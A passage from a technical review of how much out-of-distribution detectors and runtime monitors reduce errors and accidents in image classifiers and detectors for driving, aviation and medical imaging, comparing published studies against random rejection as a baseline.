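The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored system, so a monitor divides a fixed amount of hazard into the part it removes and the part it leaves. The availability cost measures how much availability the system loses by using the monitor.

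For a plain classifier, the simplest choice is to count every accepted error as one unit of hazard and every rejected correct answer as one unit of lost work. The three measures then reduce to counts. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and its monitor rejects 60 of those errors along with 90 correct answers:

| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Errors rejected: 60 of 1,000 | 0.060 |
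| Residual hazard | Errors accepted: 40 of 1,000 | 0.040 |
| Availability cost | Correct answers rejected: 90 of 1,000 | 0.090 |

The detector catches 60% of the classifier's errors. This is the share of all answers that are wrong and flagged, divided by the error rate of 0.100. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, which is the share of all answers that are correct but flagged, divided by the share that are correct, 0.900.

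With these counts, the measures only restate familiar ones. They become more useful when the returns reflect real consequences. Guérin and colleagues point out that misreading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is much less serious than misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. A hazard analysis could supply a different penalty for each mistake.

### Counting errors and counting accidents

Guérin and colleagues tried the measures in three settings. The first used a small CIFAR-10 classifier that was 79% accurate on ordinary test images. They added images with altered brightness and compared two monitors. One used features from the classifier, and the other used features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. Both monitors flagged unusual features with a standard outlier-detection method, with the threshold set to reject 30% of the training images.

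The comparison between the monitors depended on the target, as in the failure-detection experiments described earlier. When the target was altered images, the autoencoder monitor had a much higher safety gain than the other monitor. When the target was the classifier's errors, the autoencoder monitor still removed more hazard but had about twice the availability cost.

The second setting was a driving simulator, in which a car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The car braked if a neural network detected a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor raised an alarm if the image had too little contrast or if objects appeared implausibly suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels. They scored the monitor first by whether it rejected frames in which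 the network made a mistake, then by whether it prevented accidents.

In the third setting, a drone that had lost track of its position had to find somewhere to land. A network labelled each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the system proposed landing sites. The monitor re-examined each site at full resolution and rejected any that seemed to contain road or building. If no site remained, the drone opened a parachute where it was. The test used 70 images and five altered versions of each, 420 in all. The researchers did not measure availability cost because the only aim of an emergency landing is to protect people.

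| System | What counts as hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classifier features | Wrong answers | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder features | Wrong answers | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Car | Frames with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe sites accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not measured |
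| Drone | Safety of the site chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not measured |

The car's monitor removed 76% of the hazard when scored by frames, with little loss of availability. It removed only half when scored by accidents, and it reduced the car's availability by 80%. About eight of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented about four of those accidents.

The availability cost rose so much because the fallback stopped the car for the rest of the run at the monitor's first alarm, even if that alarm was false. The monitor rejected about a quarter of the frames. Counting frames also treats all detection errors alike, although many would never have led to a collision.

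The drone's two rows use different scales, so their figures can't be compared directly. In the first row, gain and residual add up to 1, so 0.805 is effectively the share of the hazard removed. In the second, they add up to 0.320, so the monitor removed about 34% of the hazard, which is still less than half the share in the first row. Much of the difference comes from false alarms. If the monitor wrongly rejects the only safe field, the drone may come down on a road instead, and the safety gain for that image can be negative.

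An earlier paper on the same landing system, *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), found that, of the monitors it tried, the full-resolution check contributed the most to safety. Combining it with two others could score well on the monitors' own metrics but add little to the safety of the whole system. The paper suggests that a good monitor may need richer information about the scene, which, of these three, only the full-resolution check had.

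### Comparing a monitor with random rejection

Any monitor that rejects enough inputs will remove some hazard, even if it chooses them by rolling dice. A fair test therefore compares its safety gain with that of a random monitor that rejects the same share of inputs. For a plain classifier, the published measures are enough to work this out. The share rejected is the gain plus the cost, and the error rate is the gain plus the residual, so

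safety gain of random rejection = (gain + cost) × (gain + residual)

| Monitor | Share rejected | Errors among rejected inputs | Errors among all inputs | Safety gain | Gain of random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classifier features | 22.8% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder features | 48.8% | 37.7% | 32.4% | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| Car, scored by frames | 25.2% | 74.2% | 24.7% | 0.187 | 0.062 |

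The monitor built on the classifier's own features was no better than chance at selecting errors, so its safety gain of 0.074 came only from rejecting nearly a quarter of the images. The autoencoder monitor was slightly better than chance, but most of its larger gain came from rejecting almost half of all images. The car's monitor removed three times as much hazard as random rejection when scored by frames.

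The car's monitor loses this advantage when it is scored by accidents. If the car had stayed parked in a random 80% of the runs, it would have lost at most 80% of its availability and avoided about 80% of the accidents, or six or seven out of eight. The monitor lost as much availability but avoided only four. With so few accidents, this could be bad luck, since random parking would avoid four or fewer about 6% of the time. But the result gives no reason to think that the monitor stopped the car at the right moments.

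Random rejection is a baseline for a deployed monitor, as an AUROC of 0.5 is for a ranking. Comparing against it also accounts for the threshold and, when the comparison counts accidents, for the fallback. A monitor that does not beat random rejection should be replaced, however large its safety gain, and one that does may still have drawbacks that outweigh that gain.

### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

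How much safety a monitor adds also depends on the system it monitors. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested five versions of a neural network that was learning to drive, each in 2,400 simulated scenarios. A separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. This monitor was not an OOD detector, but the method would also work for evaluating one.

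To measure the gain from the monitor, the researchers replayed each recorded run exactly and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. An alarm that came too late to prevent the crash counted as a failure. They did not simply repeat the run with the monitor switched on, because a false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the original hazard.

The monitor prevented between 54% and 76% of crashes, depending on the network and the traffic. These are the averages over four levels of traffic for two of the networks:

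| Network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Prevented by the monitor | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less training | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.154 |
| More training | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.174 |

Further training made the car safer without the monitor but more dangerous with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, and more of the situations that remained were ones it could not. Developers who assumed that the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual rate.

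Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their networks were early in training and crashed far more often than any real car. The replay method also favoured the monitor, because it left out crashes that a false alarm might cause, such as a rear-end collision after sudden braking. The warning applies to OOD detectors too, so developers who retrain a classifier need to measure the detector's safety gain again.

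### The assumptions behind the figures

Safety gain is only as realistic as the safety return the developers choose. In the driving experiment, the car stopped from one frame to the next, and hitting the pedestrian was the only accident that counted. A real car takes time to stop and can be hit from behind. Both effects would reduce the monitor's gain, but the figures leave them out. None of the three experiments included a person who had to respond to the alarm.

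The experiments were also small, and Guérin and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the measures. The car's monitor was a pair of hand-made checks, and the CIFAR-10 monitors relied on a small network of modest accuracy. Better detectors might perform much better, so the figures are weak evidence about OOD detection in general. They are stronger evidence that a monitor's apparent value depends on how it is evaluated, because the car and the drone each had one monitor, and its apparent value changed greatly when the researchers changed what they counted. The survey of monitors reports a similar pattern in other work, where simulation revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* has since used the three measures to evaluate monitors for driving, and Dario and colleagues have used them to evaluate monitors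 for runway detection.

The measures also don't determine how much availability to give up for a given safety gain. In the driving experiment, the researchers had a pedestrian step out in every run, and 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor. The monitor gave up about 11 runs' worth of driving for each accident it prevented, which would be a good trade at that accident rate, since each run was short. If only one run in a million would have ended in an accident, and the monitor still prevented half the accidents while giving up the same share of driving, it would give up 1.6 million runs' worth of driving for each accident it prevented.

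## Evidence from driving and aviation

A handful of studies on cars and aircraft measure errors or accidents while a monitor is running. Most count errors on still images, some evaluate simulated journeys, and very few involve a real vehicle. Most of the studies monitor an object detector rather than a classifier. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image, so it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or draw the box in the wrong place.

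### Three monitors for finding a runway

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on an object detector that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The network got an image wrong if it missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. Its box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

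They compared three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the limits of a normal approach, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees.
- The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
- The OMS monitor examines the network's internal values. It is a version of Outside-the-Box, described earlier, that learns only from correct detections.

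Many researchers would call the third monitor an OOD detector too. Dario and colleagues reserve that name for monitors that examine only the input, because an odd internal value may come from an unusual image or a mistake by the network.

The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images. The last column is the error rate among the images each monitor accepted, calculated from the other three.

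| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, mostly because they reject 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have cut it to 12.0%. For a pilot or autopilot relying on an accepted image, the chance of an error falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

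The OOD monitor contributes almost nothing to that improvement. On its own, it removes 4.1 percentage points of error, while rejecting the same number of images at random would remove 3.9. Adding it to the other two monitors rejects another 13% of images, but the network is wrong on these about as often as on the images that remain. The OMS monitor is more selective, removing 4.0 points where random rejection would remove 2.1.

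The OOD monitor also rejected 19% of unaltered images. The paper's example cut-off of 1%, applied to both ends of all four measurements, would reject at most about 8% of the training images. The new runways probably differed enough from the old ones to put many more images outside the limits, which is the same problem Balachandran found with thresholds set on training data.

### Fog, blur and noise

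The OOD monitor did much better at its intended job. Dario and colleagues made 15 altered copies of the test set, applying excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise at three levels each. They left the flight data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not help. These are five of the 15 results, again as percentages of all images:

| Alteration | Errors without a monitor | Errors accepted by OOD monitor | Correct answers rejected by OOD monitor | Errors accepted by OMS monitor |
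|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, level 3 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 40.1 |
| Noise, level 1 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 28.0 |
| Noise, level 3 | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 |
| Fog, level 2 | 26.1 | 6.2 | 58.7 | 20.4 |
| Frosted blur, level 2 | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 |

The OOD monitor let no errors through in six of the 15 tests, but it rejected at least 99.8% of the images in each of those six. With the mildest noise, the network was still right on 68% of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct answers.

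When the monitor accepted a fair number of images, it chose them poorly. Under level 2 frosted blur, the network was wrong on 40.6% of accepted images, compared with 38.6% of all images, so rejecting images at random would have worked better. In six of the nine tests without a zero, the error rate among accepted images was higher than with no monitor, though sometimes only slightly.

Rejecting everything can still be the right decision. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, so a system that rejects them all loses little. With the mildest noise, rejecting every image is worthwhile if an error does more than about three times as much harm as a rejection. Errors may be that much more harmful during a landing if a pilot can take over or climb away and try again.

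The OMS monitor was far less effective on altered images, catching between 6% and 34% of the errors, depending on the alteration. The OOD monitor caught at least 70% in 11 of the 15 tests. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor built on the network's internal values is vulnerable to whatever disturbs the network. They recommend checking the image first, then using the OMS monitor for finer decisions about the images that pass.

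They also argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare, but they conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images to be deployed in safety-critical systems. The experiment involved no landings, and no pilot or autopilot had to respond to an alarm. Each image was counted separately, although a real approach would produce a long series of them.

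### Missed cars in road photographs

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* also counts errors on still images, but uses real photographs taken from cars. Its monitor learns from labelled examples which conditions make an object detector miss things, so it is not strictly an OOD detector. It sorts conditions into ten groups using the weather, road type, time of day and measurements such as brightness and contrast. Each group has a rule that a person can read.

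The rules marked two groups of city street images as unreliable: very dark images from clear nights and certain images from overcast days. The researchers excluded both groups from the system's operational design domain and tested the monitor on the remaining images, about 2,300 of the 2,626 set aside for testing.

In about 11 of these photographs, the object detector missed a car in the zone directly ahead, an error the researchers counted as hazardous. The monitor caught none of these misses and rejected 3.2% of the photographs without such a miss. Its safety gain was therefore zero, although the paper's abstract claims that it increased safety more than competing monitors did. The researchers suggest that excluding the worst conditions had left little hazard to remove.

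Eleven cases are too few to show that the monitor is useless. A monitor that rejected 3.2% of images at random would also miss all 11 about 70% of the time. Another monitor, based on a neural network, caught 85% of the hazardous misses, but it rejected 77% of all the photographs, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 77% of the hazardous misses.

The comparison between monitors is also imprecise. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the published totals range from 0.38% to 0.57% of images, which suggests that the monitors were not all tested on the same errors.

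The same paper's safety case illustrates the gap between image errors and accidents. It assumes that a car encounters a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and that every missed detection causes a crash. This gives a rate of 5.1 crashes per 10,000 images, or about 18 an hour at ten images a second. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because the system would hit the stopped vehicle only after 14 misses in a row. A realistic estimate would require data on how often at least 14 misses occur in a row.

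### An OOD detector that can cancel braking

In one emergency-braking system, rejecting an input makes the car less cautious, which is the opposite of the usual effect. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a complete safety case for this system, SMIRK, which was built for a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, an object detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian and draws a box around any it finds. An OOD detector then examines the area inside the box. If that area looks unlike the training data, the car does not brake.

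The purpose is to prevent ghost braking, in which a car brakes hard for something harmless. The simulated world contained pedestrians and simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. An independent team tested the system on images that the developers had not used, and these are the results for objects within 80 metres:

| | Object detector alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
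| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The OOD detector rejected every simple shape. Without it, the system would have exceeded its limit of one false detection per 1,000 images. But it also discarded nine correct pedestrian detections for each false detection it removed.

More than 90% of those discarded detections were of one figure, a male construction worker. The developers had trained the system on three adults in casual or office clothes, and the independent test used a businesswoman, a child and the worker. The OOD detector added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the worker, presumably because he looked least like the people in the training images. The detector was in one sense right to flag him as unfamiliar, but the car should still have braked for him.

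An earlier internal test used two more adults in casual or business-casual clothes as pedestrians, and adding the OOD detector raised the number of misses only from 173 to 193. The problem with the detector became clear only when the test included someone dressed differently.

SMIRK nevertheless met all its requirements, which allowed it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 25 simulated runs with a pedestrian in the car's path, it braked every time and hit two pedestrians, both of whom started no more than 20 metres ahead. In 13 runs with a simple shape, it never braked. All the runs included the OOD detector, so they don't show how many collisions the detector caused or how much ghost braking it prevented.

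The developers found two further limits. The OOD detector was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. When they gave it the whole camera image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not a small unfamiliar object, because the background dominated the input, so they had to give it only the area around each detection.

### Warnings before a simulated crash

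*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), another early study, tested whether a monitor could give warning before a simulated car crashed or left the road. The monitored networks produced steering angles from camera images, rather than classifying the images or detecting objects in them. The researchers recorded 72 runs of two laps each, using three networks on three tracks. Some runs used the conditions the networks had trained on, and the others added darkness, rain, snow or fog.

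The monitor, SelfOracle, measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs each image. It averages the errors over recent images so that one odd frame does not set it off, and raises an alarm if the average is too high. An alarm counted as a success only if it fell within a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the incident.

One of the two best versions of SelfOracle raised an alarm in 405 of 526 such windows (77%). It also raised false alarms in 4.6% of normal windows in familiar conditions and 11.9% in the added darkness and bad weather. A stricter threshold reduced the false alarm rates to 0.2% and 5.2%, but it then caught only 56% of the incidents.

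The warnings were almost as good six seconds before an incident, which surprised the researchers. They caution that the test runs had some bad weather nearly all the time, so the monitor may have been responding to the weather and not to an approaching crash. If it raised an alarm throughout bad weather, it would have done so before any crash that happened in that weather.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes a related weakness. SelfOracle is connected to the driving network only by having learned from the same images, so it cannot detect whether a particular network drives well in rain. This weakness shows in the 2019 results, where SelfOracle caught a similar share of incidents for all three networks. Two of them had about 200 windows before incidents, and roughly a third of the alarms for them were correct. The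 third network was safer, with 121 such windows, but only a fifth of the alarms for it were correct.

The researchers scored the recordings afterwards, so no alarm triggered a fallback. The results measure how often a warning came before an incident, but not how many incidents a response would have prevented. SelfOracle and SMIRK both use autoencoders, which tend to be less consistent on driving images than detectors that measure distances between features. A newer detector might do better in the same tests.

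### Flight tests and taxiing

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in real flights rather than on images alone. A drone stood in for an air taxi approaching a landing pad. An object detector looked for people on the pad, represented by puppets, and the drone had to abandon the landing if the detector found any. A monitor checked that the drone stayed between 20 and 50 metres up, flew no faster than 10 metres per second, kept its camera within 10 degrees of its usual angle and remained inside a set area. It also checked the same four image properties as the OOD monitor in the runway study, which took the idea from this group's work.

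The researchers conclude that such monitoring "can support performance as well as the safety of the operation". This claim is justifiably cautious, because the flights took place over one airfield, in daylight and good weather, and so included few of the unexpected conditions an OOD detector is meant to catch. The flights do show that a monitor of this kind can run on an aircraft in flight.

An earlier project on taxiing aircraft gave its OOD detector a much smaller role. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a neural network that estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centre line from camera images, and the aircraft steers using this estimate. Three monitors separately estimate how far the aircraft has strayed from the line, using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and motion sensors. The system relies on whichever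 is most trustworthy at the time and orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. The other three determine when the aircraft should slow or halt, and this one helps it resume normal taxiing afterward. This is one way to address the problem, mentioned earlier, that a system may be unable to return to normal operation after entering its fallback. An OOD miss is also less dangerous in this design, because the other monitors can still detect the aircraft drifting off the line.

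The project tested the design with deliberately bad networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. According to Assured Autonomy, a website about the research, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and a simulated defect. In the examples shown, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

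These are before-and-after demonstrations without failure rates, and the improvement came mainly from the position monitors. Torens and colleagues add that the published work gives few details of how the conventional image-processing monitor checks its own video input. Glare or darkness could affect that monitor and the neural network at the same time.

### The search for field data

No public field data appear to show how many accidents OOD detectors have prevented, and no public incident report appears to identify a detector in operation. Some companies may use them without disclosing it.

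The closest evidence comes from Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, which includes software meant to detect when poor visibility is affecting the system's performance and warn the driver. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, calls this software a degradation detection system, but its job is similar to an OOD detector's. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into failures of the software, which it has since upgraded to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. The investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

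In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks about a potential failure to detect poor visibility and alert the driver early enough to respond. Electrek reports that NHTSA found Tesla's software had missed ordinary road conditions that made it harder for the cameras to see in the crashes under review. Tesla has updated the software, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

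These crashes show that a monitor on public roads can miss the conditions it is supposed to catch, or warn too late. An investigation into failures includes only the cases that went wrong, so it cannot measure how much the monitor improves safety. To estimate that, the regulator would also need to know how often the cars met poor visibility, how often the software warned the driver, and how many of those drives would have ended in a crash without a warning.

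## Evidence from medical imaging and diagnosis

Detectors have a safer fallback in medicine than in driving, because a flagged scan can usually wait until a doctor reads it. Researchers can also use archives of scans with known diagnoses to count a classifier's errors. Even so, most medical studies measure how well a detector spots unfamiliar images, and far fewer count the wrong diagnoses it prevents.

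### Which shifts change the diagnosis

A medical image may be unfamiliar to a classifier because it comes from another scanner or hospital, or because it is blurred or badly exposed. These are covariate shifts, and they may leave the diagnosis unchanged. The diagnosis is always wrong under a semantic shift, which occurs when the image shows the wrong part of the body or the patient has a disease missing from the training data.

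Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested classifiers on four tasks. They altered the images and held back some hospitals or batches, and some varieties of disease, during training. The table gives the AURC in per cent (lower is better) for accepting answers based on ordinary softmax confidence.

| Task | No shift | Altered images | New site or batch | New variety of disease |
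|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | Not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | Not tested | 12.1 |

The kind of shift that harms a classifier most depends on the task. A change of clinic hardly affected a skin lesion classifier, but new types of lesion severely reduced its performance. The new benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data. In cell microscopy, altered images reduced performance the most.

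None of the eight other confidence scores reliably prevented confident errors. The best still had an AURC of 45.5% on the new skin lesions. One score beat all the others when the researchers held back one skin clinic but did poorly when they held back another. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) had compared nine scores on six medical datasets without any shift, and no advanced method consistently beat softmax there either.

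Accuracy can also fall for reasons that an OOD detector may miss. When a Vietnamese hospital began using a chest X-ray classifier, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of abnormal scans caught, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that many of the missed scans showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images. Such an X-ray may look ordinary apart from the fracture. Abnormal scans were also rarer at the hospital (28%, against 48% in training), which lowers precision by itself and may explain part of the fall.

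The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) distinguishes harmful shifts from benign ones, which leave performance almost intact, and criticises most research for detecting shifts without measuring their effect on performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), monitoring the input images was useful for detecting that "something has changed" at two outside sites, but it did not reliably predict that tumour classification would get worse.

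### Scanner settings and cancer survival

*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well detectors identify a shift and how much the shift reduces accuracy, using CT scans from 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. Its networks predicted the risk over time of death, or of the cancer returning locally, regionally or in a distant part of the body.

The scans differed in pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. For each setting, the researchers trained on the more common values and tested on 100 familiar and 100 shifted scans. For example, they trained on slices 2 mm thick and treated 2.5 mm slices as OOD. Four outcomes and four settings made 16 combinations.

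Accuracy, measured by the concordance index (C-index), fell in all 16 combinations, by 0.001 to 0.299. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by risk.

Detectors designed for classifiers did badly. For predictions of death, the energy score had an average AUROC of 0.41, so it tended to rate familiar scans as more unusual than shifted ones. The score rates inputs with larger logits as more familiar, but in these networks the familiar scans had strongly negative logits and the shifted scans had larger ones.

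Zhao and colleagues therefore added a simple detector of their own, HazardDev. It divides the future into eight intervals and compares the predicted risk in each with the average for the training patients:

s(x) = sum over intervals of (predicted risk − average predicted risk in training)

HazardDev had the best average AUROC for every outcome, but its 16 individual values were all between 0.52 and 0.65. The formula subtracts the same averages for everyone, so it ranks patients by total predicted risk. A very ill patient scanned with familiar settings can also get a high score.

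Its AUROC barely followed the loss of accuracy, as these five combinations show:

| Outcome and setting | Loss of C-index | HazardDev AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Death, exposure time | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Local return, exposure time | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Local return, tube current | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Regional return, slice thickness | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Distant return, exposure time | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Over all 16, the Spearman correlation was 0.050. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.258, but it falls to about −0.08 without the bottom row of the table.

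In the first two rows, the shift is among the easiest to detect but does little harm, so alarms would send doctors to recheck predictions that are nearly as good as usual. In the next two, the shift does much more harm but the detector performs close to chance, so most of the bad predictions would go unflagged.

The formula allows both. If a new setting raised every patient's predicted risk by the same amount, HazardDev would flag the scans, but the C-index would not change because the patients would stay in the same order. If the setting raised some patients' risks and lowered others', the order could be badly wrong while the average score stayed the same.

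The evidence is limited because only 134 of the 2,366 patients (about 6%) had a regional return, so the C-index for that outcome could vary a lot by chance. Sixteen combinations are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and an AUROC of 0.65 counts as "easy to spot" only relative to the other results.

### Detector rankings on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors using 14 datasets and three classifiers. The classifiers recognised dividing cells in tissue slides, surgical instruments in videos of gall bladder operations, and Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans.

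The benchmark sorts shifts into three grades:

- Covariate-shifted images keep the same labels but come from another scanner or a different type of MRI, or have smoke in the surgical view.
- Near-OOD images show other kinds of tumour, other instruments, or brains with strokes or large tumours.
- Far-OOD images come from a different medical field or part of the body, such as MRI scans of the heart.

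Gutbrod and colleagues count CT scans of the same Alzheimer's patients as near-OOD for a classifier trained on MRI, because it can't be expected to read them reliably even though the labels are unchanged. They also want detectors to flag covariate-shifted images, because hospitals often have too little data to make a classifier robust to them. Full-spectrum evaluation would count those flags as false alarms.

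These are near-OOD AUROCs for six of the detectors:

| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| ASH | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| MSP | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Most of the top detectors on natural images ranked lower on medical images. ASH, which did very well on ImageNet, came twelfth of 24. Detectors based on features generally beat those based on logits, and ViM, which uses both, came closest to working well on both natural and medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep the features of familiar images closer together.

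Confidence failed badly as a way to detect unfamiliar images in the surgical videos. The classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled familiar images "grasper", and 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments in operations on pigs.

The winning detector uses a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, with weights learned from examples of OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading, because it seems to respond mainly to differences in equipment. It was nearly perfect on tissue from another species, scanner and institution, but much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution as the training data. An unfamiliar disease in a patient at the hospital that supplied the training data would be similarly hard to detect.

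Missing a shift isn't always dangerous. Several detectors performed poorly on moderate smoke, but the smoke often lay away from the instruments and probably didn't affect the classifier either. The main results give the classifiers' accuracy only on familiar images, so they don't show which misses were harmful.

### Wrong scans, poor images and rare diseases

The case for detectors is strongest when a classifier receives the wrong kind of image, which happens in practice. People enter the labels that record an X-ray's body part and view, and *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* notes that these labels are often wrong or missing. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* describes a chest X-ray system, intended only for frontal views, that relied on such labels and analysed a side view.

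Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, built a classifier for photographs of the retina that also gives an uncertainty score. With one fixed threshold, it flagged these shares of images it should not diagnose:

| Images | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional retinal scans (wrong type of image) | 6,396 | 99.8% |
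| Everyday photographs | 17,125 | 96.2% |
| Poor-quality retinal photographs | 1,066 | 89.4% |
| Untrained retinal diseases, first set | 1,380 | 86.7% |
| Untrained retinal diseases, second set | 502 | 82.3% |

The same threshold flagged 9.8% of ordinary test images. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different detector. It scored perfectly on images of the wrong organ and on some kinds of noise and motion artefact, but its scores on unseen diseases varied.

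*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a check meant to admit only brain MRI scans, but the test was easy. It used 50 MRI scans and a mix of 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images, with no brain CT scans or corrupted MRI scans.

Rare diseases are much harder to detect. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), a network learned 26 common skin conditions, and the detector had to flag 937 cases of 65 rare ones it had never seen. MSP had an AUROC of 0.72. Training with examples of 68 other rare conditions and combining five networks raised this to 0.83, but FPR95 was still 61%. Adding more rare conditions to the training data kept improving detection, so larger collections might improve it further.

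### Errors before and after referral

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the retinal classifier improved when they withheld the flagged images. All the images in this table show conditions from its training data:

| Test images | Number | Referred | F1, all images | F1, accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 2,010 | 9.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Another source | 435 | 23.2% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
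| Early or ambiguous disease | 3,716 | 47.6% | 77.2% | 91.9% |

The accepted diagnoses were much better in every case, but on the hardest set an eye specialist would have to read almost half the images. The researchers removed the referred images from the calculation, so the figures don't include any mistakes the specialist might make.

None of these images shows an unknown disease, so the gain came from withholding doubtful diagnoses of known diseases. Several other studies test referral based on low confidence alone. Their results support failure detection but provide little evidence on whether OOD flags reduce errors.

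An early study, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, found that referring the most uncertain 20% of retinal images raised accuracy from about 87% to at least 90% on the remaining images. More recently, *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports that withholding 18 of 1,000 predictions caught 12 of the 34 errors, which lowered the error rate from 3.4% overall to 2.2% among the remaining predictions.

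*SpatialUQ* (2026) reported a weaker result on chest X-rays. Referring 1,091 images, or 4.3% of the test set, caught 10% of the errors (640 of 6,399), more than twice as many as random referral would catch.

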